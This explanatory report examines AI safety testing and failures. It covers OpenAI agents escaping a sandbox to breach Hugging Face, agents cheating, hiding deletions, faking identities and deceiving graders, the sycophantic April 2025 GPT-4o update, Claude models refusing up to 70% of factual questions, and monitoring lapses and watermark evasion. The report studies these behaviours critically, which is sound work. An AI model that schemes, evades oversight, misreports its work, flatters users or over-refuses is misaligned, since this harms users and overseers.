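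Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found a severely misaligned model when they tested each other's models. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, according to Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, so Anthropic's tests gave outsiders safety results that OpenAI hadn't published.

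In some of OpenAI's tests, the two Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of factual questions. This kept their error rate low but made them less useful than o3 and o4-mini, which answered more questions and got more wrong. Anthropic's system card for the two Claude models had no comparable figure.

The scheming tests, which put models in extreme situations to see whether they would secretly work against instructions, were harder to interpret. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reported that reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest scheming rates, and that the average was below 25%. The pattern was clearer for attempts to talk models into breaking their rules. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models generally resisted these attempts better than chat models such as GPT-4.1.

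A competitor has no reason to test a rival's models leniently, and each company had tests that the other lacked. But the exercise covered models already in public use, so it could not have stopped a bad release.

### Which companies publish such results

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish evidence that they test for these behaviours before release. Anthropic says it has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers "blocker deception", which is when a model fails to mention something that blocked its work, such as a missing file. In two tests, the GPT-6.2 models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI still released them, and said that added instructions in its coding product substantially reduced the omissions.

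Governments sometimes run safety audits themselves. AISI used Petri to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Every action was simulated, and the model's cyberattack classifiers were turned off to show what it would attempt. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model carried out attacks that nobody had asked for, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, and sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers.

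The other large developers had published less by the end of 2025. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro measured whether the model had the skills to deceive its overseers, not how often it tries to. xAI reported Grok 4's dishonesty rate on a public test. Meta's model card for Llama 4 covered weapons, child safety and cyberattacks, but had no results for deception. These documents are old for this field, so they don't establish what the three companies test now. Companies may also run audits without publishing the results.

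### How far released models differ

Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, launched a public tracker of its test results in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test runs each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

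Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker and from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
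| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly lie between 1.2% and 7.8%, according to Faisal, so the order of the models near the top means little. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large for sampling error to explain. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

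Gray Swan's figures don't show whether Google and xAI tested for cheating. Gray Swan tested finished models with scenarios that it keeps private. A developer whose model scored badly may never have looked for cheating, may have used a test that missed it, or may have found it and released the model anyway. A low score also has several possible causes, since better training can reduce cheating without any change in how the company checks its models before launch. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a single score is a poor guide to a company's general practice.

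### Checks before and after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and were looking for the answers. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident that describes the checks in place in unusual detail.

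The test ran in a sandbox meant to be isolated from the internet, and a cybersecurity tool monitored it for suspicious activity. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block cyberattacks in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. That was reasonable for such a test, but it made the remaining checks more important. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products and without the automatic review of risky actions. In experiments after the breach, the product's instructions and surrounding software could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

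OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had used them mainly on the coding agents its staff work with, rather than on research models in training or testing.

OpenAI staff received several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through an improvised channel and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff told them they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, another alert showed that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber testing on July 7. The agents compromised Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, and OpenAI stopped the tests only after a further alert on July 19.

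Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs the company had missed or failed to act on. The June decision is easier to understand, because a hacking test is expected to produce activity that resembles hacking. By July 5 the evidence was much stronger, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. As a result, the decision to resume did not take into account what one team had seen in May.

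OpenAI has since extended the monitoring of reasoning to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models, and aims to cover every use of a model connected to tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule may matter more than the monitors, because in June staff received an alert and let the run continue.

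OpenAI says its new monitoring would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the models were very explicit in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automatic graders. But OpenAI had improved its detection of this kind of behaviour with hindsight, and the next incident may look different.

OpenAI made similar additions after other incidents. The company says that when staff saw new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, it paused access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had stopped training Astra for two weeks and was keeping a larger training run on hold while it worked on new safeguards.

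These problems extended beyond OpenAI. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped tests, and on the same day AISI revealed that an agent in one of its own tests had faked identities to plant malware (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). The unauthorised actions in AISI's tests involved both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

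OpenAI's researchers also reviewed the reasoning from the relevant training runs as part of the investigation of the breach. They found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training, before any evaluation. Some of this behaviour had earned the model a reward, which made the model more likely to repeat it. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when METR began reviewing its systems. OpenAI says it now monitors them.

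## The April 2025 GPT-4o update, step by step

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily. Some of the company's own testers had disliked the new version before the launch. OpenAI explained the events in a short statement that week and a longer post-mortem on May 2. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reconstructed them for the New York Times from interviews with current and former employees. OpenAI's account and the Times's agree on the outline but differ on several details that affect how bad the decision looks.

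### How OpenAI chose the version called HH

Engineers had made many versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe, to improve the model's skill in science and coding, as well as vaguer qualities such as intuition. They had also been working on ChatGPT's memory, which lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

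These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreeable answers. OpenAI came to believe that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the ratings this way before, although it had collected them for a couple of years. He may not be quite right, since OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents such ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models.

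Developers had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. A made-up example shows how they could still do harm together. Suppose the existing rewards score an honest reply 0.10 points higher than a flattering one. One change adds 0.06 to the flattering reply's score and another adds 0.05. Either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead, so training still discourages flattery, but both together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.01, and training begins to encourage flattery.

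Staff narrowed the candidates to the handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety evaluations, then ran an A/B test. A version known inside the company as HH clearly won. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the Times. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and his product team had by then come to treat the rate at which users returned as an important measure.

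HH's win was weaker evidence than it looked. Thumbs ratings had helped train the update, and they are also among the measures OpenAI uses in an A/B test. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well when approval is the measure, whether or not its answers are better, so the test was a poor check on the new reward signal.

### What the testers said

HH also had to go through a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

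OpenAI's account is milder. OpenAI says some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

Both versions could be true. A complaint about over-the-top validation is a complaint about sycophancy, even if a colleague records it as being about tone. The Slack discussion may also never have entered the formal test results. OpenAI admits that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

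The difference still matters because a manager can do little with a vague feeling that something is off, but can easily check a complaint about excessive praise. Staff could have given a few hundred ordinary prompts to both HH and the existing model and counted the flattering replies. OpenAI has an interest in making the warning sound vague, and the anonymous employees may want to have been right. Internal messages from that week would probably settle how specific the warning was.

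The accounts also suggest different orders of events. OpenAI describes the A/B test as the last step in its usual process, but the Times reports that HH had already won its A/B test when Model Behavior objected. If so, the testers were arguing against a version that already had good test results.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", when the evaluations and the A/B test were positive. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried the model liked it, and in the post-mortem called this "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks.

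OpenAI had some reason to launch, since a company that held back every update someone disliked would release very few. But waiting another week while staff investigated the complaint would have done users little harm, because GPT-4o was already in use and OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle.

Neither account names the person who made the final decision. That July, four former US government technologists listed this as an open question in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), along with what the company had known about sycophancy before the launch.

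### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The company later listed its failure to announce the update proactively among its "communication errors", even though Altman had posted about it. It also admitted that its release notes had included too little detail about the changes.

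Users complained right away. When one of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In a more worrying case cited by Georgetown Law, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had fuelled anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged impulsive actions.

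By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. They replaced wording that encouraged ChatGPT to match the user's tone with instructions to be direct and avoid flattery, according to prompt text that an outsider extracted and Fortune (2025) published. A prompt change takes effect quickly because it doesn't require retraining the model. Sanmi Koyejo, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune that a full solution would need more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

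OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday, April 28, and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. That Monday, the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find out what had gone wrong. According to the Times, they concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI was more cautious in public, calling its explanation an early assessment. It said that several changes may each have contributed and that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. These explanations are compatible, but the post-mortem contains no measurements of how much each factor contributed.

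### The version that came back

OpenAI said the rollback had returned users to a version with "more balanced responses". This was GG, which it had released in late March. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates. The Times reported that the company did not go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

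OpenAI's leaders saw signs of trouble before HH. In March, Altman and others received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked several of his deputies to look into it.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Most users had HH for only about four days, so it probably explains few of these cases. The rollback replaced HH, which had embarrassed the company, with a milder version that hundreds of millions of people continued to use.

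GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o then, but some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. GPT-4o stayed available until February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

### Whether an existing test would have caught it

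OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic, but its release process did not include a sycophancy evaluation. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance and mirroring (a model's tendency to imitate the user), but that work was not part of the process either.

Cost was not much of an obstacle to testing for sycophancy. Georgetown Law points to two free sets of tests that were already public, one from Anthropic's 2022 work and one from its 2023 follow-up. A new test can also be quick to build. On April 30, five days after OpenAI finished releasing the update, Thacker (2025) published *Introducing the Glazing Score*, which describes a test of whether models validate obviously irrational beliefs.

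It is less certain that the older tests would have caught this particular fault, because sycophancy takes several forms. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how it emerges in training, measures three of them separately:

- whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back;
- whether it repeats the user's opinions;
- whether it protects the user's self-image, for example by offering emotional validation or accepting a doubtful premise.

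Most of the public complaints about HH were of the third kind, but Anthropic's 2022 test measures the second. A model could pass that test by giving the same answer on taxes to a retired teacher and a business owner, while telling both that they were geniuses. The 2023 collection comes closer to measuring the third kind, since some of its prompts ask for feedback on writing that the user claims to like or dislike. But the score depends on how much the feedback changes with the user's opinion, so a model that praised everything excessively could still look consistent.

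Requiring only that HH be no worse than GG, the model it was replacing, would have set a weak baseline, because GG was itself too flattering. Even so, users noticed the difference between the two almost immediately, so a direct comparison on prompts like the cereal cafe one would very probably have revealed it.

A bad score might not have stopped the launch, because in April 2025 OpenAI used its tests for misbehaviour such as deception mostly to track progress. But it would have given the Model Behavior team a number to set against the A/B result, and management could not have called the warning purely subjective.

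### Adler's retests

On May 8, Steven Adler asked what such tests would have shown and whether the rollback had worked. He wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and so didn't know its model was acting against the company's own goals. He tested ChatGPT for sycophancy himself. In his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, he called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that "we're a long way from making AI behave". The rollback had finished nine days earlier, and his conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI had simply removed a fault.

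Later experiments by other researchers give more detailed reasons to distrust a single test after a fix. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in 390 scenarios designed to elicit sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved some validation. Each model went through the scenarios twice, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with a prompt that told it to put accuracy first.

The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in every model. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from 64.4% to 7.4%. But all eight models became worse at validating users who deserved it. Astra's failure rate on those scenarios rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini's from 5.5% to 41.8%. Just over half of these new failures were in the two more serious grades, while nearly all the remaining sycophancy was mild. A company that changed its system prompt, as OpenAI did on April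 27, and then tested only for flattery could conclude that it had solved the problem, without noticing that the model now withheld deserved validation more often.

Results can also go out of date. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5's behaviour through the API reversed within two months, while GPT-4o's stayed roughly the same. Six days after publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a related warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in all settings.

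### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

OpenAI made about a dozen promises in its two statements. It has clearly acted on some of them.

- **Sycophancy evaluations.** OpenAI promised to make these part of its release process. In the system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, OpenAI gave results from a fixed set of test messages, on which the new main model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). It also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, where it was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The A/B test of HH had lacked any such measure.
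- **Openness about small updates.** The company said that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to explain even subtle changes. When it updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August 2026, OpenAI published a separate safety report, with mental health evaluations and, for the first time, tests of behaviour towards users under 18. Staff ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most people use.
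- **More control for users.** By late 2025 people could choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

Other promises concern decisions inside the company, and outsiders have little way to check them. OpenAI said it would give more weight to spot checks, put long-term satisfaction ahead of immediate reactions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. System cards are of limited help because OpenAI bases their results on offline evaluations unless it says otherwise (OpenAI, 2026, GPT-5.5 system card), and HH's offline evaluations had also generally looked good.

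OpenAI's most important promise was to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B test looked good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's objection could have stopped HH.

The 2026 system cards explain what follows from a test result more clearly for severe risks than for behaviour. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the family as High capability for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risk, and describes the safeguards it added as a result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also links a High rating for cyberattack capability to specific protections. Behaviour scores, such as the emotional reliance score in the GPT-6 Astra card, have no known threshold.

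OpenAI recently paused staff access to the model built for long tasks, which shows that bad behaviour can now interrupt a model's use inside the company. But it also released GPT-6.2 despite the worse results for blocker deception, so such a result doesn't seem to stop a launch automatically.

The best evidence that OpenAI had kept this promise would be an update it withheld because testers disliked how the model behaved. Such a case could easily stay secret, because the company publishes system cards for the models it releases and has no obvious reason to announce a personality update it never released.

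## Why companies leave tools unused

Before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, its researchers had published classifiers for emotional dependence, and anyone could download a sycophancy test for free. A lack of technology therefore can't be the whole explanation. Companies rarely say why they leave a tool unused, so outsiders have to infer many of the reasons from what a company measures, promises and later does.

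### People may use a safer model less

If a safety test leads developers to make a chatbot less flattering, some users may come back less often. Managers who track the return rate will see that loss within days, but they will probably never see the benefit, because nobody can count the crises the change prevented.

OpenAI did not always track usage closely. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to record how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial among staff who had judged their work by how impressive the research was. By the time of the GPT-4o update, though, the product team relied on the rate at which users returned.

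The best evidence that this measure can conflict with safety comes from October 2025, two months after the less flattering GPT-5 became the default model. Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four anonymous employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to the Times. Their account is stronger than most anonymous testimony because they were describing a written announcement that the whole company had received.

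The Code Orange message did not order anyone to drop a safety test. That same month OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to users in distress, and it had released the model knowing that it was less validating. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong said it tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is a fair measure for most products, but in OpenAI's own trial with MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average, so a high return rate can reflect dependence as well as usefulness.

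The fear of losing users is a plausible reason to keep a flattering model, but a poor reason not to run a detector. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Even if the share among daily users were three times as high, and a detector drove all of them away, OpenAI would lose less than half a percent of its daily users, far less than the 5% it wanted to gain. A change to the model's personality affects every user, so it could drive away many more.

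### Research tools without an owner

A research team's job usually ends when it publishes a tool. To turn the tool into a release check, someone must choose the test conversations, decide what score is acceptable, run the test on every candidate model and update the test as models change. This is routine engineering that earns researchers little credit, and the people who manage releases may not know the tool exists.

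OpenAI admitted in its post-mortem on the GPT-4o update that its research on emotional reliance had not "yet become part of the deployment process". It also conceded that it reviewed general behaviour less formally than severe risks such as cyberattacks. The company didn't say whether anyone had been responsible for connecting the research to the release process, but the history makes it reasonable to infer that nobody was.

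OpenAI staff had worried about emotional dependence since 2020, when the companion app Replika was using the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued about companionship and manipulation in memos and on Slack. Krueger and others thought Replika's use of the technology was risky, while some colleagues said adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Another debate followed in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, threatened users and told a journalist that it loved him.

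But OpenAI did not study ChatGPT's effect on users' emotional well-being until after it demonstrated a more humanlike voice mode in May 2024. One of the researchers described that study to the Times as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find". Years of concern had led to arguments and a rule for developers, but not to regular measurement. Krueger said later that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

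OpenAI had some reason to wait, since a new research tool is seldom ready to decide a launch and no company could responsibly let every new classifier block releases within weeks, but that reason weakens with time. The work was feasible once OpenAI made it a priority. The company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025, about seven months after it published the classifiers and after months of press coverage and a lawsuit.

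### Precise numbers and vague doubts

Managers often have to weigh a precise number against a vague impression. Suppose a company gives an old and a new version of a model to 100,000 users each, and 50% of the first group and 51% of the second come back the next day. That difference is almost certainly real, because it is about four and a half times what chance would typically produce. Ten expert testers also try the new version, and four feel uneasy about it. The share of all such experts who would feel uneasy could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

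The first result looks much more solid, but it only shows that people come back, not whether the model flatters them. A manager who compares the two results by their precision may ignore the only one that concerns the possible harm. OpenAI's decision to launch the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts fits this pattern. The company later said it should be "critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing".

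Doubts about measurement are often justified, though. False alarms are a good reason not to use a classifier to single out users with a rare problem, but a much weaker reason not to use it to compare two candidate models.

Such a comparison can also quantify a vague doubt. If a company has enough time to run the test, it can't reasonably ignore a warning for being vague.

### Privacy and the cost of scanning conversations

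To find users in distress, a company has to use software to scan conversations that may be about illness, sex or family quarrels. An employee may then read the ones it flags. Users who know this may share less, and some may stop confiding in a chatbot that would have directed them to help.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report why OpenAI searched conversations for fraud and other misuse months before it began searching them for signs of self-harm, so it is unclear how much privacy influenced the company. OpenAI did eventually search for signs of self-harm, so neither privacy nor cost ruled that out. The earlier searches had a clearer basis, since the law required the search for child exploitation material and the others targeted people who were misusing the product.

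Computing costs depend on how a company uses the classifiers. Running all 25 of OpenAI's first classifiers on 10,000 test conversations from a candidate model would take 250,000 classifications, less than 1% of the number the company's researchers ran for their study. Long conversations cost more to process, but a company that can afford to train the model can easily afford this test. Scanning every conversation on ChatGPT would be far more expensive, and paying people to review the flags could cost more than the computing.

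Privacy is a serious objection to scanning real users' conversations, and especially to having staff read them. The objection hardly applies before a release, when developers can use simulated users or conversations that volunteers have agreed to share.

### Legal exposure

A company that measures a harm creates a record of it. If someone later sues, their lawyers can ask for that record and argue that the company knew of the danger and did too little. An executive worried about this might prefer that the company not measure the harm.

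This explanation is conjecture based on companies' incentives, not on a document or a witness describing such a decision. Santa Clara University quoted Adler's remark about companies publishing what reflects well on them, but that remark is about disclosure, and a company can measure a harm without publishing the result.

The Raine family's complaint uses OpenAI's own flags on Adam Raine's messages as evidence against the company, which shows that the risk is real. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, so its lawyers had good reason to think about what its records contained.

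But OpenAI's conduct that autumn doesn't fit the theory well. In October, two months after the Raines sued, it published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional reliance. A company trying to avoid evidence that it knew about harm would not have announced that hundreds of thousands of its users might be in crisis each week. Leaving a tool unused is also legally risky, because lawyers can argue that the company should have known about the harm and had an easy way to find out. The Raines make a similar argument in their complaint about technology that OpenAI allegedly had and did not use to intervene.

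### Competition

A company that delays a model to test it or add safeguards may lose customers to a rival that does neither. Each company might accept the delay if the others did too, but be unwilling to go first. OpenAI and Anthropic have both allowed for this in their safety frameworks.

OpenAI added a clause about rivals in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It set itself four conditions:

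- it must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed;
- it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The Preparedness Framework was still in force in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

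The last condition presumably requires safeguards more protective than the rival's, which could be a low bar. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI normally required an 8, and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 4. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 5 and still be more protective than the rival. If every other developer had the same clause, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them. The condition on overall risk is the real limit, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself. The promise of a public acknowledgement is more useful to outsiders, because it should let them tell whether OpenAI has used the clause.

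Anthropic's earlier framework set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not keep up, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and replaced the pause commitment with more flexible responses. One executive said it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

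City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* described a narrower change, in which Anthropic would no longer halt a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains an appendix on commitments related to competitors. On either description, competitors' actions now affect whether Anthropic will hold back.

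These are good sources on motive, because Anthropic cited competition even though the admission was embarrassing for a company with its reputation. The changes make it easier for a company to set aside an alarming test result, but neither framework includes an instruction to skip tests. Competition can also shorten the time available for testing, even if no framework authorises it.

The best argument for such clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little. If a rival already offers a model that helps people build a weapon, a second company that withholds its own mostly just loses business and influence. The argument is strong only when the two models are equally dangerous and equally easy to obtain, because a more capable or more popular second model could put the same help within reach of many more people. The argument doesn't work for harm that a company causes its own users,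 because a rival's flattering chatbot doesn't make it safer for ChatGPT to reinforce a delusion.

### OpenAI's text watermark

OpenAI's text watermark is the best-documented case of a finished tool that the company held back. It detects whether ChatGPT wrote a text, so it could not have caught misbehaviour such as sycophancy or deception. The case is still unusually informative because internal documents reached the press, OpenAI replied with technical objections, and the company later released a watermark under legal pressure.

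A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and several are often good choices. A watermark slightly shifts these choices according to a secret pattern. Readers don't notice the pattern, but software with access to it can test for it.

Marked text is easier to detect reliably when it is longer. In a simplified scheme, a secret key divides the possible words into two equal halves at every step, and the model picks from the favoured half 60% of the time instead of 50%. In 200 words by a human, about 100 will come from the favoured half by chance. If the detector flags any 200-word text with at least 117 such words, it will wrongly flag about 1% of human texts and catch about 69% of marked ones. With 400 words and a threshold of 224, it will wrongly flag about the same share of human texts and catch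 about 95% of marked ones. With 2,000 words, the company could set the threshold at 1,107, wrongly flag only about one human text in a million, and still catch almost every marked one.

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT, and that it was 99.9% effective given enough text (summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector*, 2024). The tool grew out of a project by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who spent two years on safety research at the company. Staff had debated the tool for about two years, and it had been ready for about one. The Journal quoted a person familiar with the project as saying, "It's just a matter of pressing a button" (reproduced in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*).

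The Journal had also seen the results of two surveys from April 2023, which Willison (2024) quoted. In a worldwide survey commissioned by OpenAI, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other survey, 69% of ChatGPT users believed that such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. Survey answers are a poor guide to behavior, but a possible loss on that scale would worry any product manager. Because the question assumed that a rival had no watermarks, a rule that applied to every company would remove much of the problem.

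OpenAI replied by updating an earlier blog post to confirm that the watermark existed. It called the watermark highly accurate, even after local changes such as paraphrasing, but said that anyone could easily defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. The company also worried that a detector might stigmatise people who write in English as a second language by correctly identifying their legitimate use of ChatGPT as a writing aid.

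OpenAI's remaining objection was that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations across a large volume of text, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024). The company said it was exploring cryptographically signed metadata instead, which would produce no false positives.

These objections have some force. Willison concluded that a watermark would be both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because determined cheats could use a different model. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* gives a good answer to the concern about effectiveness. Watermarking can realistically aim to make evasion harder, so that people can identify most text from popular models, even if it doesn't catch everyone. Many students who paste an essay from ChatGPT would never think of translating it into another language and back to avoid detection.

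OpenAI also could have limited the harm without shelving the tool. Its staff had discussed offering the detector to educators or to companies that help schools identify plagiarism. But in June 2024, the company decided to look at less controversial alternatives. It also wanted a plan by that autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation on the subject, and feared losing its "credibility as responsible actors" without one. This suggests that managers were thinking about politics and reputation as well as false positives.

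### What changed in 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make AI-generated text identifiable by machines. The duty applies from August 2, 2026 to new systems and from December 2 to those already on the market, according to Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. On October 5 OpenAI announced that it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Developers anywhere can turn on the watermark for some models, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the watermark detector.

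OpenAI calls the new technology textGrain. Rijo (2026) reports the company's test results in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. When a quarter of the words were changed, detection fell to 17%.

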